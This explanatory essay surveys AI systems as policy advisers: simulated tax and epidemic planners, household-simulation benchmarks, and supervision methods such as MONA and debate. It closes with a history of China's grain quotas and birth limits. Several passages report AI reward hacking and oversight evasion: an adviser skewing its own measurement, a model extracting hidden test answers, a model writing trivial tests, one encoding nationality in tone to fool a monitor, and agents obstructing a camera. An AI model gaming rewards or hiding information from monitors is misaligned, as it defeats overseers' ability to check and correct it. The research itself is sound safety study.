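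In TaxAgent, the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity, whereas in the AI Economist the planner had to give up some productivity to gain equality. The two studies measure productivity differently, one as average wealth and the other as income. Even so, their simulations lead to different conclusions about whether redistribution raises or lowers output.

### A language model as mayor in an epidemic

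In the study by Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, the language model GPT-5 nano plays the mayor of a city of one million for a year. Every week it receives recent case numbers and a few of its past decisions, forecasts next week's cases and sets business restrictions between 0% and 100%. People in the city move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. The number of new infections each day is

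β × susceptible × infectious ÷ population

β = 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × G) × b × random noise

where G is the level of restrictions and b is the public's own caution. People stay infectious for ten days on average, so without restrictions each early case infects 0.2 × 10 = 2 others. The epidemic shrinks once that number falls below 1, which takes restrictions above 62.5% if the public does nothing. In one version of the city b is always 1. In the other, people become more careful as cases rise, and 2,000 cases a day are enough to halve transmission.

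The researchers tested four kinds of mayor ten times each. Some prompts included a paragraph explaining how epidemics grow and how restrictions slow them. Some runs averaged the decisions of ten copies of the model.

| Mayor | Total cases if the public does not react | Total cases if the public reacts |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Baseline | Baseline |
| One copy with the explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
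| Ten copies, averaged | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Ten copies with the explanation | About half | About a third fewer |

Averaging the copies' decisions made the unaided mayor worse. Averaging reduces random errors, but it cannot remove a tendency that all the copies share, and the prompt told every copy to keep the city open by default. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan also point out that one copy's decision to lift all restrictions can lower the average.

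The explanation accurately described how the simulator worked, including whether the public would react. A real mayor has no such explanation and gets conflicting advice and late figures. The prompt also had a flaw that may have slowed the simulated mayor's response. It presented the average number of cases per day as the week's total, next to a reminder that the city usually has 700 flu cases a week. A reported figure of 700 therefore meant about 4,900 cases that week.

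The prompt asked the mayor to balance health against the economy, but the researchers scored only cases, transmission and forecast accuracy. A mayor who closed every business from the first decision until the end of the year would have had fewer cases than any of the four. The study also counted infections rather than deaths, and a year is too short to show how closed schools or bankrupt businesses affect people later.

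### Delayed effects and the pull towards doing nothing

An interest-rate change can take several quarters to affect inflation. In October 2026, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, described a way to train a language model on such delays. They connected a small model to six macroeconomic models, which are sets of equations for how an economy moves from one quarter to the next after a shock. Each quarter the language model reads the state of the economy, picks a policy lever and chooses how far to move it. The simulator then calculates

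loss = sum over quarters and targets of weight × (value − target)²

The targets include inflation, output and, in some of the models, unemployment. The language model receives a reward when the loss falls, minus a penalty that grows with the size of its action.

A system can learn to do nothing when a policy's penalty comes immediately and its benefit comes later. Suppose a programme loses the system 1 point in each quarter it runs and earns 20 points only if it runs for four quarters in a row, for a net gain of 16. A system that tries the programme at random in one quarter out of ten will complete all four quarters only once in 10,000 attempts. In nearly all its other attempts it loses between 1 and 3 points, so training makes it act even less often. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine".

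Training also has to assign credit among the four decisions. Dubey and colleagues plan to compare two methods for doing this. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns to estimate how promising each situation is, so it can reward an early decision before the final result arrives. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares complete runs and gives every decision in a run the same credit, so it learns nothing if all the runs end with the same total.

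The researchers expect PPO to do better than GRPO when effects are slow. They base this on another team's experiments with text-based games, in which a small model succeeded at one task 59% of the time when trained with PPO and 2% of the time when trained with GRPO. But PPO cannot give credit to a sequence of actions that the system never tries, so they plan to start some of the training with examples from a simple rule-based controller.

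Dubey and colleagues have not yet reported results for any trained planner, and their paper's tables for those planners contain placeholders. They have checked that shocks move the simulated economies and have scored a few hand-picked actions.

| Simulated situation | Action | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Small rate cut (0.05) | 216 | 219 |
| Recession | Large rate cut (0.50) | 216 | 248 |
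| Weak growth with high inflation, inflation weighted more heavily | Small rate rise (0.05) | 334 | 333 |
| Weak growth with high inflation | Large rate rise (0.50) | 369 | 378 |
| Rise in firms' costs | Medium rate rise (0.25) | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Four of the five actions made the score worse. Dubey and colleagues suggest that an action can look harmful over a short period even if it stabilises the economy in the long run. That may be right, but they have not yet scored the same actions over a longer period, and the results are equally consistent with the actions being harmful. They also plan to test whether a planner trained on one economic model does well in another, and to test planners on pandemic scenarios and on past surprises in the European Central Bank's interest-rate decisions.

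### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

A tax planner that learns from simulated workers is limited by how realistic those workers are. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on six surveys of US households. The models read about a household's past and the state of the economy, then predicted its answers to questions on topics such as spending, earnings, job searches and moving house. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had 12.2% less error on numerical questions than a forecast of no change. A conventional machine-learning method trained separately for each task had 19% less. The models were about as accurate on surveys released after their training data ended, so they were probably not repeating answers they had seen.

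Some tasks involved a policy or a shock, such as the US stimulus payments of 2008 or the loss of a job. On the numerical tasks of this kind, Fable 5.1's error was 13.6% lower than that of a forecast of no response. But three of the leading models greatly overestimated how much people spend when their income rises. When a survey asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income households would spend or donate, the median answer was 5%, while the models predicted 30% to 40%. A planner that tested tax cuts on households simulated by these models would expect six to eight times as much extra spending as the median household reports. The average household may spend more than the median one, and people do not always do what they tell a survey, but neither is likely to explain a gap that large.

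The models also predicted the most common outcome too often. Half of the unemployed people in one task were still unemployed a month later, but the leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. Picking the most likely outcome can be a sensible way to predict what happens to one person, but doing it for everyone distorts the simulated population. If half of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, about 13% are still unemployed after three months, compared with 91% if only 3% leave each month. A planner working with the second population would see mass long-term unemployment and might design an expensive programme to reduce it.

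Small models did worse, which is a concern because the LLM Economist and the six-model project both use them. Before any extra training, the smallest model in the benchmark, Qwen3.5-4B, had about 30% more error than the no-change forecast. Huang and colleagues trained it on survey data and averaged 16 predictions for each question. Its error on ordinary numerical questions fell to 13% below that of the no-change forecast, better than any of the leading models. On questions about responses to policy, which they had kept out of the training, its error also fell but was still 13% above that of the no-change forecast, which assumes that nobody responds.

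HouseholdBench scores state forecasts, so even a high score on the policy tasks would not show that a model can predict a policy's effect.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a language model to predict which flexible workers in China, such as the self-employed, join a public pension scheme and which of two schemes they choose. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false enrolments, the model scored 0.93 on workers from the 2019 survey whom it had not seen in training, and averaged 0.75 across four other surveys. Its score fell this much between surveys of the same country taken within two years of each other, so it would probably fall further after a reform.

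The model's information includes whether people had enrolled before and for how many years they had paid. That helps to predict who is enrolled under the present rules, but it may be a poor guide to who would join under new ones. The model also receives a measure of affordability:

burden = minimum yearly contribution ÷ the worker's resources

where resources are the largest of the worker's income, household income per person and household net assets per person. Li and colleagues treat the more generous scheme as affordable when the burden is below 25%. Suppose a worker has resources of 40,000 yuan and the minimum contribution is 12,000, a burden of 30%. If the government cut the minimum to 9,000, the burden would fall to 22.5% and the model might predict that the worker joins. But the 25% line comes from comparing workers with different incomes in provinces with different rules, and no one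 watched workers respond to a cut. The researchers call the model a tool for simulating policy but leave tests of changed policies to future work.

A simulated population can closely resemble a real one and still give the wrong estimate of an effect. Suppose that in a trial, support for a law averages 60 points among people who saw no message and 62 among those who saw one, an effect of 2 points. One simulation gives averages of 61 and 67, and another gives 50 and 52. The first is closer to the real averages in both groups but estimates an effect of 6 points, three times the real one, while the second is 10 points too low in both groups but estimates the effect correctly.

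Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that language models simulated people's answers almost as accurately as simple regressions but estimated treatment effects much less accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none, and had three language models simulate each participant's answers. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 points for two regressions fitted to real answers. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

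Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate. The researchers compared prompts using data on people who had seen no message, the only data that someone planning an untested policy would have. Answers were most realistic when the prompt included examples from similar respondents, but this worsened the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Prompting the model to reason from people's values to their behaviour improved the estimates in eight of nine, but a test of realism would not reliably have selected that prompt. Across countries, the correlation between realism and accuracy about effects was only 0.10.

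The errors were largest for behavior, which the experiment measured with a task that planted trees. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11). In the simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and one prompt raised it to 0.75. Because simulated people act on their opinions far more than real people do, a planner could easily mistake a popular policy for one that people will comply with.

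Li and Ji tested small, older models, and only on climate topics. The newer models in Vivalt's study beat simple benchmarks, but they forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants. A simulated population might estimate effects more accurately if it ran on a stronger model, but its builders would have to show this by comparing its estimates with the results of real trials, since realistic answers are not enough.

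### What a good score is worth

A high score in a simulator shows that a rule does well if the simulator's assumptions are true, and that the planner could find it. Both findings can be useful. If simulated workers discover a way to avoid a tax, a ministry may learn of a loophole. If the mayor handles an epidemic badly with perfect case numbers and full compliance, there is little reason to expect it to do better without them. But the score does not show how large the rule's effect would be in a real country, or even whether the rule would help.

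The score can also measure something other than the outcome people care about. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) search for the best combination of measures against harms from AI. The 31 possible measures against political manipulation give 2^31, or just over two billion, combinations. One language model rewrites a fictional story about the harm as if the measures were in force, and another, tuned to imitate the public's ratings, judges how much less severe the harm has become. The researchers emphasise that the scores reflect perceived harm, and propose the method as a way to choose which measures deserve proper evaluation.

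Testing a rule in several simulators guards against the faults of any one of them. But if they all run on language models that overestimate how freely people spend, they will all share that error. A better check is to have a simulator predict the effects of past reforms whose results researchers have already measured, provided the language model's training data did not cover them.

Among these tax planners, only the AI Economist has been tested on real people. For the 2020 version, Zheng and co-authors paid online participants to play a simplified form of the game. The planner's tax rates balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula, whereas in the simulation they had done 16% better. The participants played for small payments, and their wages, pensions and health did not depend on the result. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan think it is not yet feasible to test AI policymakers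 in the real world.

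## Training and checking an AI adviser before the outcome is known

Developers cannot wait years to see the effects of each policy an AI system recommends, so they have to train it on feedback that arrives within minutes or days. They can reward early results, which is called outcome-based supervision, or have evaluators judge each proposal and its reasoning before anyone acts on it, which is called process-based supervision.

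A decision about famine relief shows how the two differ. Suppose the country suffers a drought while its government holds a reserve of grain. An AI adviser proposes selling the whole reserve cheaply at once, which would save 5,000 lives this year but leave the granaries empty until the government can refill them. Another drought has a one-in-three chance of coming before then, and without a reserve it would kill 12,000 more people. The government could instead sell half the grain and give cash to the poorest families, which would save 4,000 lives this year and leave enough grain for a second drought. On average, the full sale saves 5,000 − 12,000 ÷ 3 = 1,000 lives and the half sale saves 4,000.

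### Rewarding early results

If the ministry scores the adviser by the price of grain after 30 days, the full sale scores higher because it lowers the price more. After many such decisions, the system will learn to empty the reserve in every drought. The harm comes after the scoring, so nothing in the training discourages it. A surrogate index built from several early results would have the same flaw unless it included the stock of grain and the historical records showed what happened when stocks ran low.

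Waiting longer does not reliably show which advice was better. Two times out of three there is no second drought, and the full sale saves 1,000 more lives than the half sale. A government that waited for the final death toll would then reward the worse advice. The half sale is better only on average over many droughts, and a country may have just a few serious droughts in a generation.

Rewarding results also gives the system a reason to interfere with the measurement. An adviser that drafts the relief plan may also draft the list of markets where officials check prices. If it lists only markets next to the government's depots, grain will look cheap everywhere. The model that METR caught extracting hidden answers in software tests raised its score in a comparable way.

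The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described how training could then fail, using the example of a system that writes software. Suppose the ministry discovers the skewed list a year later and trains the system not to tamper again. The system may learn to leave the monitoring alone, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that an audit would catch within a year. Both behaviours earn the same score in training. In the second case, the system will still tamper in ways the ministry can't detect.

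### Whether skills learned on quick tasks carry over

Developers could also train a system only on tasks with quick results and hope that its skill extends to slow ones. Christiano debated this with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in the comments under Ngo's forum post on the risks of narrow, non-agentic AI. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a later post, discusses their debate.

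Christiano worried in an essay that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals would come to steer society. For example, a police force might lower reported crime without lowering actual crime. Ngo replied that slow real-world tasks are hard to train on, so developers will probably teach systems to reason well on quick tasks and then apply them to slow ones. He saw little reason why a system that understood the world in detail would then favour whatever was easy to measure. He pointed out that people given spoken instructions in an unfamiliar field soon grasp what the instructions are for.

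Christiano agreed that skills might extend to longer horizons, since a system could apply a short-range predictor repeatedly or deduce distant consequences from general facts. He argued that if training works for tasks lasting from a second to a month, it has already covered a range of about a million to one, and reaching two years takes only another factor of ten or so. But he thought a system could handle longer horizons in many ways without giving better answers by the standards of people's own careful judgement. A system that learned from people's ratings might equally have learned to do what they ask or to do whatever they would rate highly, and the two look almost the same during training. Given the drought, the first kind of system would keep some grain back, while the second might produce encouraging reports for ten years.

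Ngo thought better measurements would expose such a system. He distinguished measurements cheap enough to use as a training signal from those good enough to show whether a system already in use is doing its job. In the relief example, the price of grain after 30 days could be the training signal, and an independent survey of deaths two years later could show whether the system is doing its job. Another participant guessed that the better measurements could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, since developers need them only once. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful systems, and a system that had never trained on their findings would have had no practice at fooling the researchers.

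Christiano replied that developers will keep adjusting the training until their systems also do well on the better measurements, which then become targets too. He also thought that the two kinds of measurement resemble each other more than either resembles what people want. He gave the example of developers who train a system on people's ratings after a week and check it against their ratings after a year, but care about their ratings after a century.

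Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how much long-run results could shape a system. Ngo considered selection by such results a weak force because it is so slow, while Christiano thought that 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans were a realistic training set. That may be true for business plans, but 10,000 one-year examples of national policies would take up half of all the country-years in a century, and each record would show only what happened, not what would have happened under a different policy. Ngo's point is therefore stronger for public policy than for most fields. But the same shortage of records would make it hard to find out whether skills learned on quick tasks had carried over to slow ones. Christiano called these open empirical questions, and Ngo said he had no strong opinion on how likely a system was to learn to seek high ratings.

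Jonathan Uesato, who has worked on process-based supervision, was more pessimistic about skills carrying over. Commenting on proposed experiments to test whether a model that answers honestly where people can check it also does so where they cannot, he put the chance of a negative result above 80%. He expected the model to answer well enough to impress many people, but to give plausible but wrong answers more often than a model trained directly on the task. If such answers were common, he wrote, it would be irresponsible to use the model for important society-wide decisions. He had more hope for using AI on tasks that people can check, such as summarising the arguments on both sides of a dispute or guiding someone through it one sub-question at a time.

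### Judging the reasoning on paper

Process-based supervision avoids the wait for outcomes because evaluators read the adviser's relief proposal before anyone sells any grain. The adviser gets no reward for a skewed list of markets unless the evaluators approve it. If an evaluator asks what would happen in another drought, a proposal to sell all the grain gets a low mark, and the adviser learns to consider the reserve.

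Training can make the advice only as good as the evaluators can recognise. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the evaluators don't have to devise the plan themselves. But if they think only about this year's hunger, they will prefer the full sale, and training will teach the adviser to propose it. They will also reject good plans whose merits they cannot see.

Training on approval also makes a system better at winning approval, including for flawed plans. Suppose evaluators read 1,000 relief plans, of which 300 have a serious flaw. At first they approve 560 of the 700 sound plans and 60 of the flawed ones, so about one approved plan in ten is flawed. Training then makes every plan more convincing, and the evaluators approve 630 sound plans and 210 flawed ones. The approval rate has risen from 62% to 84%, but a quarter of the approved plans are now flawed.

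Uesato similarly expected training for plausibility to reduce the number of wrong answers without eliminating them, and to make the remaining ones harder to spot. He was especially doubtful about this training where evaluators lack the relevant knowledge, for example when people who speak no French supervise answers about French. Evaluators of a ten-year plan are often in much the same position, because they have never seen the results of a similar plan.

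### Approval without a reward for later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that keeps the evaluators' judgement and removes the incentive to prepare the ground for a high score later. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA score each step differently:

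ordinary score = reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA score = reward now + the evaluator's approval of the step

The approval reflects how useful the evaluator expects the step to be in the future, so the system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the evaluator.

In the relief example, the adviser first writes the list of markets and then the relief plan. Suppose an honest list gets 1.0 for approval and leads to a later price score of 0.6, while a skewed list gets 0.8 and leads to 0.9. Ordinary training adds the two scores and favors the skewed list, 1.7 to 1.6. MONA scores the list on approval alone and favors the honest one, 1.0 to 0.8. This works even if the evaluators don't notice that the list is skewed, as long as they rate it slightly lower than the honest one.

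Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs of each method. Because the model was already good at such tasks, the researchers had told it to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They think this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

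The second setting is closer to the work of a government office. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model never incurred a noticeable penalty, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and with suspicion when she was English. Under MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no difference to its decisions.

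In the third setting, a simple program pushed a block into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ended the game after the first block went in. Programs that considered rewards many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. A program that considered only the next step, with accurate approval, pushed in one block as intended. With less accurate approval, the program had to look further ahead to succeed, but within a certain range of steps it still did the job without cheating.

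### When approval depends on results

The protection weakens as evaluators base their approval more on what happens afterward. In the market example, if the ministry added the later price score to its approval of the list, the skewed list would win again once that score counted for more than two thirds of its full weight. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in the loan task when they based their approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model resumed hiding nationality in the tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the grid result and began testing approval that a model learns to give, to find out how quickly the protection fades.

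Some sensible ways for a government to improve its evaluators' judgement make the adviser's reward depend on results again. Farquhar and colleagues discuss using a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, to forecast how well a step will turn out. Traders who noticed that the list of markets behind the price score was skewed would bet on a good score. The ministry would then reward the skewed list without knowing why the traders favoured it. Officials would do better to have forecasters predict deaths, as measured by someone the adviser cannot influence. Running the plan through a simulator and approving the best result is riskier still, since that is close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

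MONA does nothing about faults within a single step. If the evaluators forget about the next drought, they will still approve the full sale. The system also still gains by persuading them that a bad plan is good. Another drawback is that MONA gives up good plans that nobody understands in advance. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which baffled experts during a 2016 match and turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact score, so people could see within hours that the move had worked. A government could not check a baffling relief plan that quickly, so giving up such plans is easier to accept in policy than in games. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

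### Having AI systems argue with each other

Evaluators could recognise more flaws with help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In the relief example, one system would defend the full sale. The other would improve its chance of winning by pointing out the empty granaries, which a single adviser that favoured the sale could leave out.

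Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. Participants who judged debates each chose a statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. About half of these judges began with a false general belief about the subject. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements, sometimes the false one. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

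| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People who read a debate, then answered a related question | 51% | 58% |
| People who questioned a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Panels of people with weighted votes | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, reading a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading a debate | 85% | 79% |

People who read a debate improved by more than chance would explain, and people with a single adviser did not. Judges who read a debate were still right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and with about 100 people per experiment, that figure is uncertain by several points. The gain on related questions was too small to distinguish from chance, so there is no good evidence that people who changed their minds about one statement understood the wider subject better.

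Debate misled some of the judges. Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer correct answers after reading the debates than before, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed their answers, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so a ministry that used many copies of the same model as a review committee could make worse decisions than one that used a mix of models.

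The AI judges also began with far more correct answers than the people, presumably because they already knew much of the material. Nobody knows the ten-year effect of a new relief scheme, so the people, who mostly started out ignorant or mistaken, are the closer comparison for judging such a policy.

Earlier results reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggest that debate tends to help when the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot see. Without such an advantage, it does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and one 2026 study found that it helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. In the relief debate, the systems would probably mention the empty granaries, because both can see that the plan uses all the grain. The debate would not establish whether the chance of another drought is one in three or one in ten unless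 one of the systems had good grounds for its estimate. At one in ten, the full sale would save 3,800 lives on average, close to the average for the half sale.

Developers can also train systems by having them debate and rewarding the one that persuades the judge. In the studies that Carro and colleagues cite, this raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, systems trained through debate exploited scoring flaws less than systems trained with a standard method that uses an AI model's ratings as the reward.

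### Tests on policy questions

The experiment closest to policy used controversial claims about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged such claims more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI system, and that their confidence better matched their accuracy. This held even for people with strong prior beliefs. AI judges given a persona did better than the human judges, whereas Carro and colleagues got mixed results from AI judges. The two experiments used different models, questions and instructions, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a ministry's reviewers. The human judges were English speakers in the United States and were not representative of its population.

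The researchers could already mark these claims as true or false. Carro and colleagues also included a statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, which judges could in principle have looked up. The MONA experiments involved programming, invented loan applications and a grid. None of the three studies asked judges to predict what a policy would do.

Researchers could run such a test on a trial that is already under way and has long-run results due soon, the kind Bernard used to score forecasts. Two AI systems would debate which of two programmes had the larger effect, and judges would answer that question before and after the debate. Comparing their answers with the trial results would show whether the debate had made them more accurate.

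A ministry could also measure how many flaws its evaluators miss. Specialists could plant serious errors in a set of relief plans, such as an empty reserve or a skewed list of markets, and count how many the evaluators find with and without AI help. Repeating the exercise after each round of training would show whether the adviser was right more often or only more convincing. The count would cover only the kinds of error the specialists thought to plant.

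## Grain targets and the one-child policy in China

Governments used numerical targets and mathematical models to set policy long before AI systems could advise them. In China, rigid grain quotas contributed to the deadliest famine in history, and a model of population growth gave leaders a scientific argument for limiting most couples to one child. The famine began within months of the grain collections, while some harms of the birth limits took decades to appear. Officials were slow to change course in both cases.

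### How the state decided how much grain to take

By the late 1950s, China's farmers worked on collective farms and ate in communal kitchens. The government had banned private grain stores and markets and stopped farmers from moving away. Each autumn the state took part of the harvest, a process called procurement, to feed the cities, pay for imported equipment and build up reserves. Villagers had to live on the rest until the next harvest.

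Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain how officials set the amount. The central government wanted all the grain that farmers did not need for food and seed. At the start of each year it gave every province a target, which the province divided among its prefectures and they divided among their counties. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice they worked from output at least two years old. Meng and colleagues approximate the harvest that officials expected as

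expected output = output two years earlier × (1 + recent yearly growth)²

Suppose a province produced 300 kilograms of grain per person two years ago and its output had been growing by 4% a year. Officials would expect 324 kilograms. If the harvest was only 270 kilograms, a quota based on the forecast would take 54 kilograms too much from each person, or about 530 calories a day.

Meng and colleagues use an invented country to show why such a quota can do the most damage in the best farming regions. Two farming regions and a city have equal populations, and each needs 100 tons of grain. The harvest is normal four years out of five and 20% lower in the fifth. Every year the government moves a fixed amount of grain, set so that people in all three places eat the same amount on average.

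| Place | Normal harvest (tons) | Poor harvest (tons) | State takes or supplies | Food after a normal harvest | Food after a poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | Takes 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | Takes 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | Supplies 134 | 134 | 134 |

Only the more fertile Region A goes hungry in a poor year, because losing a fifth of its larger harvest means losing more grain. But the 336 tons harvested that year would give each place 112 tons if the government adjusted the quotas after the harvest.

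### False reports and a late correction

Local leaders sometimes under-reported the harvest to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and to lower the government's expectations for later years. At other times they over-reported it because they were under pressure to meet a target or wanted promotion. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialisation that began in 1958, the government's output figures were too high.

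A fixed quota has one advantage, which is that a leader cannot reduce this year's collection by lying about this year's harvest. But exaggerated figures could still raise later quotas if audits missed them, so Meng and colleagues see inflated reports and rigid quotas as causes that worked together. Leaders also knew that taking too much was dangerous, and in 1957 Mao Zedong warned party members not to repeat Stalin's mistake of over-collecting grain.

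Grain output per person fell by about 15% in 1959, but the state collected a larger share of the harvest than the year before. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and death rates peaked that spring. The government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer, after a large proportion of the deaths had occurred.

The government had weakened its own ability to detect a fall in grain output. A political purge in 1957 had sent many able officials, including statisticians, to re-education. Mao had cut the meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all decisions on grain, from twice a week to six times a year. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, voiced his concerns at a leadership meeting in Lushan in July 1959, before that year's collection, but many leaders did not believe that output had fallen. Some blamed any shortfall on lax enforcement of the collective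 system, so to them even true reports of hunger were a reason to enforce it more strictly.

The harvest fell again in 1960, partly because farmers were weak and had eaten their seed. The government ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside and importing more. It used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed about 158 million people for a year at the level Meng and colleagues consider sufficient for heavy work.

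### More deaths where more grain grew

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and one well-known figure is 30 million. The political scientist Tyrene White puts it higher, at around 50 million (White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*).

Meng and colleagues first asked whether the countryside had enough food. They calculated that the 1959 harvest left rural people an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state took its share. They estimated that the population needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy children, and 804 to avoid high mortality. The 804 figure is debatable, but the average supply was also above 1,871. Mass starvation therefore required a very unequal distribution of food among rural areas.

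They then compared deaths and harvests in 19 provinces, which held 77% of the population. Because official harvest figures from the Great Leap were unreliable, they estimated output from rainfall, temperature, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to output in other years. Provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same death rates as the rest in normal years, but higher ones during the famine. Where output was one standard deviation higher, mortality rose by about half a standard deviation more.

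This is the opposite of what usually happens in a market economy, where the regions that grow the least food suffer most. It fits Sen's view that famines depend on who can get food as well as on how much there is.

False death records could have produced the pattern, so the researchers also checked it against the 1990 census. Across 511 rural counties, those with better natural conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine. A low number of survivors could reflect fewer births as well as more deaths, but it does not depend on what officials reported in 1960.

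Finally, they estimated how mortality rose with the gap between expected and actual output, and calculated how many people would have died if the gap had been zero. By this calculation, rigid quotas accounted for 32% to 43% of the famine's excess deaths. With total excess deaths estimated at 16.5 million to 45 million, that is about 5 million to 19 million people.

Meng and colleagues call this a crude calculation. They had to reconstruct the output officials expected, and they could not separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late. Their comparison with a fully flexible system also leaves out the effect on the cities, which would have received less grain.

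### Competing explanations for the famine

The government blamed the famine on bad weather and dishonest local officials. Other researchers have pointed to the government's preference for feeding the cities, its commitments to export grain, waste in communal kitchens and the ambitions of provincial leaders. One study that Meng and colleagues cite attributes about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, which led some provinces to collect more grain.

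Meng and colleagues tested whether more people died in the most productive provinces because those provinces were also the most radical. Their measures of radicalism included the share of people eating in communal kitchens and the scale of the 1957 purge. Productive provinces were, if anything, less radical, and controlling for these measures barely changed the results. Meng and colleagues do not conclude that politics was unimportant, since their explanation accounts for less than half of the deaths.

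The explanations suggest different remedies. If radicalism was the main cause, ending the Great Leap would have been enough to prevent another famine. If rigid quotas mattered, the government also needed to take less grain. It did both, and procurement fell to about 10% of output by 1965 and stayed between 6% and 19% for the next 20 years, though the method of setting quotas hardly changed. Output per person later fell by 5% to 10% several times without causing a famine. Because the government changed several things at once, and no later fall was as large as the one in 1959, it is unclear from this history which change mattered most.

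### From grain quotas to birth quotas

In the early 1970s, local officials who already had quotas for grain and steel began to receive quotas for births, according to White. Mao had suggested in 1957 that China should plan births as it planned production. The "later, longer, fewer" campaign now pressed people to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer.

China's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978, according to Gu and Cai (2011). The campaign relied heavily on coercion. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and officials threatened to deny registration, and with it schooling and food rations, to children born outside the quota.

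It is uncertain how much of the fall in fertility the campaign caused. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, report two estimates. One, based on differences in when provinces set up enforcement groups, is that the campaign caused about half of the fall. The other, more recent estimate is about 30%, or 0.95 births per woman.

### A missile scientist's model of the population

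Despite this fall, China's leaders worried that the large generation born in the 1960s was about to have children. They also wanted output per person to rise quickly. Song Jian, a missile scientist who had trained in the Soviet Union, offered them a forecast. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) recounts that he was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

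In 1978 Song attended a conference in Helsinki, where he met Dutch researchers who had written a paper on population control, according to Law & Liberty. Their work drew on ideas from the Club of Rome, an international group whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used computer models to argue that growth would outrun the world's resources. Song combined these ideas with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. Engineers use it to choose the thrust that brings a missile to its target. Song treated the population as the missile and births per woman as the thrust.

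Models of this kind move people through life one year at a time. In simplified form,

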